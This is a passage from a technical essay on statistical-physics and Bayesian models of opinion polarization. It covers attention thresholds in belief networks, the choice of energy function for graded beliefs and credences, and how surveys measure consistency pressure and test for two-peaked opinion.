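So far every belief has been either yes (1) or no (−1). A belief that can also take values in between responds less to its neighbours. If they lean slightly towards yes, a graded belief may move from 0 to 0.33, while a yes-or-no belief can only change by jumping from −1 to 1. The size of the response depends on the average square of the scores the belief can take. That average is 1 for yes and no but 4/9 for seven evenly spaced levels from −1 to 1, so the threshold rises from βJ = 1 to βJ = 2.25. The threshold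 is 1.5 for three levels and 2 for five, and it approaches 3 as the number of levels increases towards a continuous slider.

*Mean-field theory of the general-spin Ising model* (Waldorp, Pham and van der Maas, 2025) gives a slightly different factor, (2k + 1)/6k for a scale with 2k + 1 levels, which is 0.39 for seven levels instead of 0.44. The factor differs because the paper's sums count the neutral level twice. Counting it once gives (k + 1)/3k. The error is largest for three levels and shrinks toward zero as the number of levels grows, with both formulas approaching one third.

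Waldorp and colleagues' other results don't depend on this detail. Graded networks settle at less extreme positions than yes-or-no networks, and it takes less contrary evidence to dislodge them. The range of evidence over which history matters narrows as levels are added, but it approaches a limit above zero. Their simulations agreed well with the equations for large, densely linked networks and less well for small or sparse ones.

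At βJ = 2, the parent with yes-or-no beliefs kept her opinion until the evidence against it reached 0.53. A parent with seven-level beliefs and the same total pressure is below her threshold, so she has only one stable opinion and changes it smoothly. The threshold depends on how many positions a belief can take in the person's mind, which a yes-or-no questionnaire can't measure.

### Ten beliefs at two levels of attention

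Dalege and colleagues simulated this kind of network for the Networks of Beliefs theory. Each simulated person has ten beliefs, all linked to one another with a weight of 0.4, and each belief has seven levels. Beliefs start at random with no outside influence. In each of 100 rounds, every belief updates once in random order. The researchers ran each condition 1,000 times and recorded the average of the person's beliefs at the end.

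With attention at 0.5, the averages formed a single peak around neutral, and individuals moved around the midpoint. With attention at 2, the averages formed two peaks near the extremes, and individuals settled in one and mostly stayed there.

The mean-field equation shows whether the change should fall between those two values. J is 3.6, so with yes-or-no beliefs the threshold would be β = 0.28, and attention of 0.5 would produce two peaks. With seven belief levels, the threshold rises to 0.625. The simulation's update rule raises it again. It converts the energy difference between each level and the current one into a weight between 0 and 1, then divides by the sum of the weights. When the energy differences are small, these weights are only half as sensitive to them as the weights in the standard probability formula. Attention therefore counts for about half as much near the neutral point,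 which doubles the threshold to about 1.25.

The paper's target correlation between beliefs also supports this higher estimate. Dalege and colleagues chose the link weights so that beliefs would correlate at about 0.3 when attention is 1. If the threshold were 0.625, attention of 1 would be far above it and the correlation would be much higher than 0.3. With the halved response, the same kind of approximation gives a correlation of 0.31.

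Dalege and colleagues warn against interpreting absolute values of attention, because their effect depends on the size of the network and how densely it is linked. According to the formula, if each new belief brings links as strong as the old ones, a person with fifty beliefs on a subject has more than five times the total pressure of a person with ten. Nobody has shown that people's minds work like this. It is just as plausible that links weaken when people have more beliefs, in which case knowing more about a subject would not by itself make anyone more extreme.

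Another of their simulations uses fifty beliefs and tries to reproduce how Europeans place themselves between left and right. In the four countries they show, most people are near the centre, with small extra peaks at both ends. Flache and colleagues had attributed this pattern to several social processes combined. Dalege and colleagues left out social influence and gave 2,000 simulated people different amounts of attention. If the links again have a weight of 0.4, the estimated attention threshold for fifty beliefs is 0.23. In the three populations they tried, average attention was 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which would put about 63%, 32% and 10% of people above that threshold. The second and third populations came closest to the real data. A population can thus have three peaks, with the inattentive in the middle and the attentive at the ends. The match is suggestive at best, because the researchers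 chose the distribution of attention and did not measure it.

### What evidence does to the two camps

The two camps are the same size only when the outside evidence is balanced. Suppose that all ten of a person's beliefs receive the same outside influence τ in favour of yes. The links contribute the same energy to "all yes" as to "all no", so they cancel, and the probability of "all yes" divided by that of "all no" is exp(2 × 10 × βτ), where β is attention. Among people whose ten beliefs all agree, a slight influence of τ = 0.05 gives the yes camp a share of 73% when attention is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 99% when it is 5. Given enough time, the smaller camp therefore shrinks towards nothing as attention rises.

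A lasting split between attentive people therefore requires more than strong links. The evidence may be balanced, or different people may receive different evidence, like readers of two newspapers that disagree about vaccines. People may also be stuck in positions they took up earlier and not have had enough time to leave them.

Getting stuck is a realistic possibility, because a person who changes sides has to pass through mixed states, which become very rare as beliefs are added. At βJ = 2 with yes-or-no answers, a person is evenly split between yes and no about 0.15% of the time with ten beliefs and about 0.004% of the time with twenty.

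People's past views can then outweigh the evidence. Suppose few people care about a vaccine and their views are scattered around the middle. A scandal suddenly raises everyone's βJ to 2, while the evidence favours the vaccine by βτ = 0.2. Anyone whose average score was below about −0.2 at that moment, meaning more than 60% of their beliefs were against the vaccine, will move to the extreme no position, and everyone else will move to yes. If attention had risen slowly, most people would have had time to drift to the yes side first, and the no camp would have been much smaller.

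Dalege and colleagues simulated two groups with different evidence to try to explain why Americans' ratings of presidential candidates became more extreme over several decades while interest in the campaigns also rose. Each group has 15 people, with an outside influence of −0.5 on one group and +0.5 on the other, as if one lived in the countryside and the other in a city. Attention rises in five steps from 0.25 to 1.5. When the groups had few or no contacts with each other, they always ended at opposite extremes. When any two people from different groups had a 10% chance of being connected, half of the runs ended in opposed camps and half in consensus at one extreme. At 35%, the same as the chance within a group, every run ended in consensus, even though the outside influences still pushed the groups in opposite directions.

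### When people influence one another

The Hierarchical Ising Opinion Model of van der Maas and colleagues links many such cusps, and τ includes other people's opinions. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of opinion models from statistical physics, acknowledges that such models can look oversimplified to psychologists, and cites this one as an attempt by psychologists to adapt them. With cusps, nobody has to track every belief of every person, and van der Maas says using them makes the model tractable. An online demonstration applies the model to the Dutch dispute over Black Pete, the blackface character in the Saint Nicholas festival.

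In the mean-field equation, two friends can pull each other's opinions closer and still disagree. Suppose both have a βJ of 2, one supports the vaccine and the other opposes it, and each friend's average opinion acts on all the other's beliefs. In Abelson's equation, even a weak pull of this kind ends in agreement. In the mean-field equation, the two can stay on opposite sides until the pull, measured as attention times the weight of the friend's opinion, exceeds about 0.65, roughly a third of the pressure from each person's own beliefs. Beyond that point one of them changes sides, and which one is random because the example is symmetrical. If both had a βJ below 1, neither would hold an extreme position to begin with, and both would end up near the middle.

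Van der Maas and colleagues also derive what they call a persuasion paradox. The table of contrary evidence suggests how one could arise. A campaigner has to get people's attention before they will take in an argument, but attention also makes their present opinion harder to change. An argument that would have persuaded someone mildly interested may fail once the campaign has made her care more about the issue.

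Attention can change while people talk. *Analysis and control of agreement and disagreement opinion cascades* (2021) studies a different model, which has no networks of beliefs inside people's heads and defines attention as how closely people attend to their neighbours. Below a similar threshold of attention, people form opinions in proportion to the information they receive, while above it they form firm opinions that depend much less on that information. In the model, stronger opinions also increase attention, which strengthens opinions further. This feedback makes each person switch abruptly from indifference to commitment, and one switch can set off others across the network. If something similar happens in attitude networks, people can cross the threshold without an outside event.

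Dalege and colleagues varied the three kinds of attention in Networks of Beliefs (to one's own consistency, to agreement with friends and to the accuracy of one's impressions of them) in a population of 100 people in two loosely connected communities:

- If people paid little attention to their own consistency or to agreement with their friends, opinions stayed moderate.
- If they cared about their own consistency but not about the accuracy of their impressions, each community contained people at both extremes.
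- If they attended closely both to agreement and to accuracy, each community became uniform. The two communities ended up at the same extreme or at opposite ones, about equally often.

In the second case, each community splits internally, while in the third, the split is between the communities when they end up opposed. A survey of the whole population would show two peaks in both cases. The exact values are harder to interpret, because the paper gives a link weight of 1 for this simulation after stating that all its simulations use 0.4. By the estimate above, a weight of 1 would put the threshold at an attention of 0.5, the value used for low attention.

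Another of their simulations models a group discussion among ten people, who first settle their own beliefs and then begin to attend to one another. When they care strongly about agreeing with their friends, the whole group tends to move to one extreme. This happens less when they attend to the consistency of their own beliefs, because people with firm positions are harder to win over. For the same reason, a minority of 10 in a population of 30 can win over the majority only if the majority pays little attention to conflicts of any kind.

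#### More contact can unite or divide

In the simulation of two groups with different evidence, more contact between them produced consensus. *Consensus Formation Among Mobile Agents in Networks of Heterogeneous Interaction Venues* points the same way. In that model people move between venues such as bars, offices and comment sections, and interact with whoever is there. If all venues encourage agreement equally, the effective strength of influence between people is

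(N/n) × (⟨d²⟩/⟨d⟩²) × k

where N is the number of people, n the number of venues, d the number of other venues connected to a venue, k the strength of influence within it, and the angle brackets denote averages over venues. More people per venue strengthens the influence. So does unevenness: four venues arranged as a hub with three branches give a third more influence than four in a ring, because people keep meeting at the hub. *Consensus Formation Among Mobile Agents* applies the result to people with cusp-shaped opinions and derives a condition for consensus. Some venues may drive people apart instead, and those with the most connections do the most damage.

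*Polarisation in increasingly connected societies* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, involvement makes people extreme but fades with time. Some people then return to neutral, so there are always some centrists. More connections lead to more polarization. The paper argues that the Hierarchical Ising Opinion Model behaves similarly, because highly involved people start more conversations and are more persuasive.

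These results are compatible if contact spreads both opinions, which pull people together, and involvement, which pushes them over the threshold at which the middle disappears. Whether a better-connected society becomes more united depends on which spreads faster, and we can't determine that from simulations without data. Equations alone are unlikely to be enough either. *From cognitive coherence to political polarization* explains its model's main findings mathematically, but stresses that simulations remain necessary once people influence one another.

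#### The arrangement of beliefs

The shape of the network inside each person also matters. In *Equilibrium and dynamics of a three-state opinion model*, Ferri, Díaz-Guilera and Sayama (2026) connected everyone in a population to everyone else and varied whether each person's beliefs were all linked to one another, linked in a ring, or linked in a star around one core belief. Each belief could be for, against or neutral. Because everyone pushed everyone else toward agreement, strong pressure led to a single extreme camp.

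Adding beliefs made this consensus survive at higher temperatures, which in attitude terms means lower attention. A second belief made a considerable difference. Further beliefs soon stopped mattering in the fully linked and ring networks, but in the star each one kept adding to the effect. This is because the model divides link weights by the average number of links per belief. The weights on any belief in a ring or fully linked network therefore always add up to 1, while those on the core belief in a ten-belief star add up to 5. As a result, someone whose beliefs all link to one core belief can cross the threshold at link strengths that would leave a person with more evenly connected beliefs in the middle.

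Ferri and colleagues also let neutral beliefs support one another. In the standard formula, two beliefs scored 0 have a product of 0, so being neutral on everything gives a person no stability. In their model, two neighbouring neutral beliefs lower the energy by an adjustable amount, up to nearly as much as two that agree on yes. When this support is weak, extreme opinion appears gradually as the temperature falls. When it is strong, the change is abrupt, and at zero temperature the whole population settles on neutral instead of an extreme.

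## How to choose the energy function when the beliefs are probabilities

So far the parent's beliefs have been positions for or against a vaccine. If she states them as probabilities instead, we can rescale each probability p to b = 2p − 1 for the energy formula, so that 0% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1. A probability of 60% then becomes 0.2, and one of 95% becomes 0.9.

On this scale, the product bᵢbⱼ can rise when two credences move apart. For a parent who is 60% confident that a vaccine is safe and 60% confident that it is effective, the product is 0.04. If she raises only the first credence to 95%, the product rises to 0.18. A higher product means lower energy, so the model now treats her as more consistent, even though her credences differ by 35 percentage points.

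### Agreement and extremity

Half the squared difference, ½(bᵢ − bⱼ)², is an energy that rewards agreement and nothing else. It is zero whenever the two scores match, whether they match at 60% or at 95%. Multiplying out the square shows how it relates to the product:

−bᵢbⱼ = ½(bᵢ − bⱼ)² − ½bᵢ² − ½bⱼ²

The last two terms lower the energy of any score far from zero, whatever the other belief's score. In a network with positive links, these terms lower the energy by a total of ½Jᵢbᵢ² for each belief, where Jᵢ is the sum of its link weights. Stronger links therefore favor extreme scores as well as agreement. The choice between the two energies matters only when a belief can take values between −1 and 1. If the only answers are −1 and 1, every square equals 1, so the total reduction is the same for every set of answers and the two energies give identical probabilities.

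The smallest case that shows the difference has two beliefs, each scored −1, 0 or 1, with a consistency pressure of K = 2 and no outside influence. Applying the probability formula to the nine combinations gives this distribution of the sum:

| Sum of the two scores | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 37% | 10% | 6% | 10% | 37% |
| Half the squared difference | 22% | 16% | 23% | 16% | 22% |

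With the product, nearly three quarters of people are at one of the two extremes. With the squared difference, each of the three ways of agreeing (both −1, both 0, both 1) has a probability of 22%. There are small dips at sums of −1 and 1 because the two beliefs must differ to give those sums. As the pressure grows without limit, half of the population ends up at each extreme with the product, and a third ends up at each of the three agreeing positions with the squared difference.

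Suppose that all the neighbours of one belief in a larger network stand at 0.33, a mild yes. Under the product, that belief's lowest-energy score is 1, because any positive push favours the maximum. The belief then pushes its neighbours harder, and scores rise across the whole network. Under the squared difference, the lowest-energy score is 0.33, the same as the neighbours', so nothing pushes the network towards the extremes. With this energy, more pressure makes the parent's beliefs agree more closely, but there is no threshold at which moderate scores disappear.

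### The case for the product

Dalege and colleagues argued that extreme beliefs are less ambiguous, and in an appendix they also simulated networks of ten beliefs with six energy functions. These were the product and five functions based on signed, absolute, squared, exponential and cosine distance. Only the product made the distribution increasingly two-peaked as attention rose, which was the pattern in their survey on genetically modified food. The product also has a precedent in older simulations of dissonance.

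This is a reasonable way to choose a model of attitudes, but if researchers pick the energy function because it produces two peaks, the two peaks no longer count as a successful prediction. The comparison also covered each function only on its own. A squared-difference network could still produce two camps if its members received different evidence or had some separate reason to prefer extreme answers.

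*Mean-field theory of the general-spin Ising model* defends the product on other grounds. Waldorp and colleagues call it an instance of the law of mass action, which also appears in models of epidemics. In those models, the product represents how often infected people meet healthy ones, which determines how many new infections occur. It is harder to say what the product of two credences would represent.

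A better test would estimate from the data how much extra reward extreme answers get. In *Inverse generalized spin models of answers to questionnaires*, Armanetti, Cecchetti and colleagues (2026) fitted models that can do this to answers from eleven questionnaires, on subjects such as empathy, conspiracy beliefs and right-wing authoritarianism. One of them, the Blume-Capel model, adds an adjustable term in bᵢ² for each answer. Setting that term to zero gives the product, and setting it to cancel the extremity bonus gives the squared difference. The models with the extra term predicted the answers of people excluded from the fitting better than the plain product did. The comparison relied on an approximation because computing the exact likelihood was not feasible.

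The best-performing model also included a term for the tendency of two answers to be extreme together, regardless of direction. This term captures differences in how people answer questionnaires, since some tick the ends of every scale and others stay near the middle. An extreme answer may therefore reflect someone's answering habits as much as the influence of their beliefs on one another. However, Armanetti and colleagues found that their magnet-like models, including the plain product, could reproduce the distributions with several peaks seen in the most divisive questionnaires, while standard factor analysis, which assumes bell curves, could not.

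None of this settles the matter for credences, because the questionnaires didn't measure them. One example question in *Networks of Beliefs* uses a scale from 1 (parents should be free to refuse childhood vaccines) to 7 (all children should have to receive them). Someone who answers 4 holds a moderate policy view and may be certain of it, whereas someone with a credence of 50% is uncertain.

The argument from ambiguity is also weaker when the answers are probabilities. Suppose a parent considers many claims for which the evidence supports 60%, and 60% of them turn out to be true. If we score her by the squared distance between her credence and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), where lower is better, she averages 0.24 by saying 60% every time and 0.40 by saying 100%. The less ambiguous answer therefore makes her less accurate.

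### Coherent credences need not match

The squared difference removes the bonus for extremity, but it isn't the right energy for credences either. Probabilistic coherence doesn't require a person to be equally confident in two linked propositions. Suppose a parent thinks the vaccine is 90% likely to be safe if it is effective and 50% likely to be safe if it is not. Her credence in its safety must then be

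P(safe) = 0.9 × P(effective) + 0.5 × (1 − P(effective))

If she is 60% confident that it is effective, she should be 74% confident that it is safe. The squared difference would penalize this 14-point gap and pull the two numbers together, making her credences incoherent. An energy suited to credences would instead penalize the distance between her stated P(safe) and the value this equation gives.

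With that energy, strong pressure moves everyone onto a straight line, which runs from 50% credence in safety for people who are sure the vaccine is ineffective to 90% for people who are sure it works. The pressure doesn't favour any point on the line. If credences in effectiveness form a single peak, credences in safety will too, and they will be less spread out, because each 10-point difference in effectiveness becomes a 4-point difference in safety. The two credences would be perfectly correlated across the population, but neither would have a second peak.

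### One formula, two readings

The probability formula can describe either the spread of beliefs across a population or one person's uncertainty. In the three-belief example at K = 0.7, we read the probabilities as shares of a population, with about 42% of parents at each extreme. We can also read the same eight numbers as the credences of one parent who doesn't know which combination is true.

On this second reading, she gives each of the three propositions a probability of 50%. She thinks they are probably all true or all false, so her credence that all three are true is 42%, compared with 12.5% if she considered them unrelated. If she learned that the vaccine is effective, her credence in its safety would rise from 50% to 90%. Her beliefs are strongly linked and coherent, but she has no opinion for or against the vaccine. All 800 parents in the town could hold the same beliefs, and a survey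 of their credences would then have a single peak at 50%.

In the attitude models, strong links protect an opinion against contrary evidence, whereas in a coherent set of credences they carry evidence from one proposition to another. Suppose a trial's result is three times as likely if the vaccine is effective as if it is not. The undecided parent's credence in effectiveness rises to 75%, and the link raises her credence in safety to 70%. If an equally strong result then points the other way, both return to 50%. The order of the two trials makes no difference, so there is no hysteresis.

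On the second reading, two camps appear if each person commits to one combination. If the survey required a yes or no to each question, and each parent answered by picking one whole scenario at random according to her credences, the answers would be distributed as in the attitude model. Undecided people with identical credences would then look like two opposed camps. If they went on to reason from the scenario they had picked as though they knew it was true, they would actually divide into two camps.

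Rounding is one way this might happen. *Does belief quantization explain (some amount of) polarization?*, an informal online post, speculates that most people round their credences without noticing, partly because very small probabilities are hard to keep in mind and update. No finite amount of evidence can move a credence of exactly 0 or 1, so someone who rounds to either value can no longer respond to contrary evidence.

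For example, suppose a parent starts at 50% and rounds anything above 95% to certainty and anything below 5% to impossibility. She hears three favourable reports, each of which triples the odds that the vaccine is safe, and three unfavourable ones, each of which divides those odds by three. If the favourable reports come first, they bring her to 96%, which she rounds to 100%, and the unfavourable ones then have no effect. If the unfavourable reports come first, she ends at 0%. Without rounding, she would finish at 50% in either case. The post offers this as a conjecture. Rounding need not produce equal camps, but it does restore the dependence on history that coherent updating removes.

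### When the same evidence moves people apart

Coherent people who start from different credences can also move apart after seeing the same evidence, even if neither commits to one scenario. A *Bayesian* reasoner updates by multiplying the odds of a hypothesis by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Two people who agree on that ratio must move in the same direction, so many psychologists had treated divergence after identical evidence as a sign of irrationality.

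Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, showed that the conclusion fails once a third factor affects what the evidence means. In one of their examples, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning, but one thinks Smith has white and the other thinks Jones does, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

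To work out when this can happen, they used *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which arrows show which propositions depend on which, with a conditional probability for each dependence. They assumed that two people share the diagram and the conditional probabilities, and differ only in their starting credences for the propositions that depend on no others. The two people may move in opposite directions if some background belief can affect the evidence other than through the hypothesis; otherwise, they move in the same direction.

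Their best-known application is to a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two conflicting studies of whether it deters crime, and each side became more confident. Jern and colleagues assume that a study usually finds the truth when the expert consensus is right, but is equally likely to come out either way when the consensus is wrong. In their model, a pair of conflicting studies is therefore nearly three times as likely when the consensus is wrong (50%) as when it is right (18%). Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime and 80% confident that the experts think it doesn't. Bob is 80% confident that it doesn't and 80% confident that the experts think it does. After reading the studies, both conclude that the experts are probably mistaken, and because each believes the experts disagree with them, each becomes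 more confident in their own view. Alice's credence that the death penalty deters crime rises from 80% to 88%, and Bob's falls from 20% to 12%.

Jern and colleagues say only that this explanation is possible, since nobody knows what the participants assumed about experts. They also generated random probabilities for three network structures that permit divergence, and found divergence in 5% to 12% of trials, so it doesn't require carefully chosen numbers. But some older findings fit less well. In two experiments they review, only people with strong prior beliefs diverged, which their networks for the death penalty study can't explain. In another, participants read conflicting studies about stereotypes of homosexual people, and their general attitudes diverged but their beliefs about the specific claims did not. A model of attitudes therefore may not describe credences about factual claims.

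Their own experiment controlled what people knew by showing 417 participants how common four diseases had been among earlier patients, then giving them two conflicting test results. In one condition, one test pointed to the most common disease and the other to the rarest. The test pointing to the rarest was probably wrong, so participants should have become more confident in their first diagnosis. When the researchers first asked participants which test was more likely to be right, 43% did become more confident, compared with 22% in a control group. Without that prompt, the most common response was to become less confident. People's starting beliefs affected which way they updated, in line with the analysis, but many participants did not update as it predicts. *Rational Irrationality* (2016) takes a similar approach to climate change, fitting Bayesian networks to experimental data on people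 who respond to the same evidence in opposite ways.

These comparisons are between pairs of people or groups, so they don't show how opinion is distributed across a whole population. A hundred people like Alice and a hundred like Bob would already form two camps before reading anything, and reading the studies would only widen the gap between them from 60 to 75 points.

### From linked beliefs to factions

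Freeborn extended the idea to populations. *Change My View?* (2026) describes his model as one in which everyone has the same Bayesian network, agrees on the nature and reliability of the evidence, and sees all of it. People differ only in their prior beliefs, which may include a worldview or an opinion about whom to trust. They can still split into factions whose members agree with one another on several questions.

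We can use the example of the newspaper that reports on the vaccine to check whether such factions amount to two peaks. Suppose every parent agrees that a good newspaper is right 90% of the time and a bad one only 10%. After a long run of reports, 90% of which call the vaccine unsafe, two possibilities remain: the vaccine is unsafe and the newspaper is good, or the vaccine is safe and the newspaper is bad. Consider two parents who both started with a 50% belief that the vaccine is safe. If one initially gave the newspaper an 80% chance of being good and the other gave it 20%, the first now believes the vaccine is safe with probability 20%, and the second with probability 80%.

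Now let the parents' starting credences on both questions be independent and spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so that 10% of parents start in each tenth of the scale. The final credences in safety are as follows:

| Credence that the vaccine is safe | 0–10% | 10–20% | 20–30% | 30–40% | 40–50% | 50–60% | 60–70% | 70–80% | 80–90% | 90–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of parents | 18% | 10% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 10% | 18% |

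This distribution has two peaks, at the extremes, even though everyone has followed the rules of probability. But the result depends on how much people disagreed at the start. If the logarithms of the parents' starting odds followed a bell curve on each question, with the middle two thirds of parents holding starting credences between 33% and 67%, the final credences would still have one peak, somewhat wider than before. Two peaks appear only if the starting credences of the middle two thirds span more than about 27% to 73% on both questions.

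The parents must also think that a bad newspaper is wrong more often than right. If they thought a bad newspaper printed stories at random, their beliefs would all move in the same direction. In time they would notice that the reports were too one-sided to be random and agree that the vaccine is unsafe.

Freeborn's factions partly agree with each other. According to *Change My View?*, people's joint probabilities, which cover combinations of propositions, grow closer together as they share evidence. In the newspaper example, everyone ends up ruling out the same two combinations. They still disagree about which of the other two is true, so they disagree on both questions.

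*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) models people who test several propositions and share their results, but mistrust evidence from anyone whose beliefs differ from their own. This mistrust between people makes their beliefs correlated and polarized, whereas in Freeborn's model the split comes from relations among propositions.

#### Learning that issues are linked

Learning that two issues are linked can push people with coherent beliefs further apart. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, considers two people who must judge two issues, each with a low and a high answer. One starts with a credence of 5/8 in the low answer on each issue, and the other starts with 3/8. Both then learn that the true answers are either both low or both high, but not which. The first person's credence in the low answer rises to 3/4 on both issues, and the second person's falls to 1/4. Each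 person already leaned one way on both issues, and those leanings support each other once the person knows that the answers match.

The effect grows with the number of issues. Someone who is 60% confident in each of three propositions, and considers them independent, should become 77% confident in each after learning that they are either all true or all false. With ten propositions, she should rise to 98%, and someone who started at 40% should fall to 2%. This is the closest coherent counterpart to the attitude models, because stronger links turn moderate leanings into extreme ones.

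It can even turn one narrow peak into two. Suppose that two thirds of parents start with credences between 45% and 55%, again with a bell curve for the logarithm of the odds, and that each parent gives the same credence to all ten propositions. After they learn that the ten are either all true or all false, the distribution has peaks near 2% and 98%, each nearly twice as high as its middle. This calculation assumes that each parent's ten leanings are independent. If they all came from one general impression of the vaccine, multiplying the odds would count that impression ten times.

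Danenberg proves that this kind of divergence can last even if people keep receiving evidence, provided the evidence never settles which answer is right. With two issues that have two answers each, essentially the only public information that can cause lasting divergence on both is that the issues align. But shared evidence can't push Bayesian reasoners apart under a stricter definition of divergence that includes their beliefs about combinations of issues as well as about each issue.

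### Predictable drift

Standard Bayesian models have trouble with splits that people can predict. A Bayesian's present credence must equal the average of the credences she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If a parent is 60% confident that the vaccine is safe and expects tomorrow's news to move her to either 90% or 10%, she must think the move to 90% is 62.5% likely. She can't expect to become more confident on average, because any reason to expect that would be a reason to be more confident today.

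Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, objects that people's beliefs often move in predictable directions as they sort themselves by ideology. Someone who joins a group of vaccine sceptics can usually foresee becoming more sceptical. Dorst's longer *Rational Polarization* argues that, on standard assumptions, such foreseeable shifts are irrational whatever a person's background beliefs, so the networks of Jern and colleagues don't make them rational. Dorst rejects some of those assumptions and defends predictable polarization as rational, a position that goes well beyond ordinary coherence.

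The attitude equation fails the same test if we apply it to credences. The climb from 0.01 to 0.96 at a βJ of 2 happened without new evidence, and in probabilities it is a rise from 50.5% to 98%. A parent who knew her mind worked this way could predict the rise, and to be coherent she would have to avoid it. The equation might still describe how some people's credences behave, but the drift would then be a bias in their judgement, and researchers would have to find evidence of it in the credences themselves.

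## How to measure pressure and test for two peaks in survey data

To test the attitude models on real people, researchers need to measure consistency pressure and determine whether opinion has one peak or two. No survey question measures the pressure directly, because it is the product of attention and link weights, which can't be observed. Researchers therefore use proxies: how much people say they value consistency, how involved they are in a subject, how much they think about it, and how strongly answers to different questions correlate within their group.

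### What the stand-ins may measure instead

The most direct way to measure pressure is to ask people about it. In the first of the two surveys for Networks of Beliefs, Dalege and colleagues asked people how important it was to them that their beliefs about genetically modified (GM) food did not conflict. Participants answered on a seven-point scale with labelled ends, the same format as the questions about GM food itself. This is a problem if some people tick the ends of every scale, because they would report both strong concern for consistency and extreme views on GM food even if neither affected the other.

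The survey gives some reason to worry about this. People who said their own consistency mattered tended to say the same about agreeing with their social contacts (a correlation of 0.53) and knowing what those contacts really thought (0.51). The last two correlated with each other at 0.77. A habit of giving high ratings would produce such correlations, but so would a general dislike of conflict. Three separate factors fitted the answers much better than one, so a rating habit can't fully explain the correlations.

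Dalege and colleagues also calculated each person's energy, or potential dissonance, from their answers. People with higher energy reported more inner conflict (a standardized coefficient of 0.42), and people who valued consistency had lower energy (−0.21). The first result supports treating energy as dissonance. The second is harder to interpret, because the product formula gives low energy to extreme answers, and people with extreme views may be more likely to say they value consistency.

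*Involvement* is a broader term for how much a subject matters to someone. *The involvement concept* (2024) traces it to the ego-involvement of the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues, which later researchers extended piece by piece. Two surveys that report "involvement" may therefore have asked about different things. One common version is personal importance, which is plausibly connected to attention. According to *Government policy and citizen passion*, Americans who attach great importance to their view on a policy are likely to think about it often and to see the competing candidates as far apart on it. Importance may therefore partly measure a sense of conflict between two sides.

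It may also measure identity. PsyPost's *Linking personal identity to political issues predicts a preference for extreme candidates* describes six studies with over 3,000 participants. In the last study, 807 people discussed corn subsidies with a language model that prompted some of them to connect the issue to their identity. Only those people shifted significantly towards extreme candidates, although the others also discussed the subsidies, which should have raised their attention. This is some evidence against a theory in which attention alone makes opinions extreme, but a significant shift in one group and a non-significant shift in the other don't prove that the groups differed. Preferring extreme candidates is also not the same as holding an extreme opinion.

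Self-reports are also limited because people may not know how strong their attitudes are. Miller and Peterson (2004) call these reports meta-attitudinal and distinguish them from operative measures, which researchers derive from how people form or express a judgement. One example is how long someone takes to answer a question. Operative measures are not affected by rating habits, but a fast answer may come from practice rather than from a tightly linked set of beliefs.

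Sherif, Kelly and colleagues, in *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action*, looked for signs of involvement in how people judge statements. In one of their methods, participants sort statements into as many categories as they like. In five studies, involvement varied among people who held the same position, so involvement is distinct from extremity. More involved people also made coarser distinctions when judging beliefs about a group they belonged to. If they treat their own beliefs the same way, they need less pressure to split, because the threshold is lower for beliefs with fewer levels. A sorting task could therefore measure how many positions a person distinguishes, which the models need and ordinary questionnaires can't provide.

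Attention is also ambiguous, because a person can attend closely to a subject without attending to whether her beliefs about it agree. Brauer (2004) argues that experts' tasks affect how extreme their judgements are. Working out the implications of each alternative in a choice makes experts concentrate on specific features, which leads to fairly moderate evaluations. The evaluations are moderate because they average more considerations. If a parent's beliefs about a vaccine don't influence one another and are each as likely to be favourable as unfavourable, the average of three typically lies 0.58 from neutral on the scale from −1 to 1, while the average of twenty lies 0.22 from neutral. Someone who studies a vaccine in detail may collect more separate considerations, and her overall view will then become more moderate unless the links between them are strong.

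The remaining stand-in, *connectivity*, summarises the link weights that researchers estimate from a group's answers. It doesn't depend on what people say about themselves, but it can't distinguish people whose beliefs influence each other from people who have heard different things. Suppose half the voters in a group read a newspaper that makes them 80% likely to answer each question about a candidate favourably, and the other half read one that makes them 20% likely to. Even if no voter's beliefs influence each other, answers to any two questions will correlate at 0.36 across the whole group, well above the 0.23 at which ten linked beliefs split into two camps in the model.

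### Counting the peaks

Once researchers have a measure of pressure, they must decide whether opinion has two peaks among the people who score high on it. The four invented towns from the first section, along with a fifth, show how the usual statistics behave. In Town E, the vaccine is popular. From "strongly against" to "strongly in favour", the numbers of people giving each answer are 1, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 60. The figures below come from applying the standard formulas to these counts.

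| | Actual peaks | Bimodality coefficient | Dip after spreading out the answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A: one narrow peak | 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Town B: one wide peak | 1 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Town C: two moderate peaks | 2 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Town D: two extreme peaks | 2 | 0.79 | 0.10 | −0.23 |
| Town E: one peak at the end | 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.74 |

The *bimodality coefficient* is

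(skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

where skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is and kurtosis measures how much of its variation comes from people far from the average. A perfectly even distribution scores 5/9, or about 0.56, and researchers take higher values as a sign of two peaks. By that rule Town C has one peak and Town E has two, which is the wrong way round. The formula goes wrong in Town E because lopsidedness raises the numerator. This matters for vaccines, since most people in many countries are in favour of them.

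The *dip test* compares the distribution of responses with the closest distribution that has one peak. It calculates the share of people at or below each point on the scale under both distributions, and the dip is the largest difference between the two shares. With 100 people, a dip above about 0.05 is significant at the usual 5% level.

The test assumes people can answer anywhere on a continuous scale. When they can choose only from seven options, the running total climbs in steps, and a smooth curve can't follow them. On the raw answers, the test gives Town A a dip of 0.11, more than twice the cutoff, even though the town's answers clearly have one peak. Surveying more people makes this worse, because the cutoff shrinks while the steps remain.

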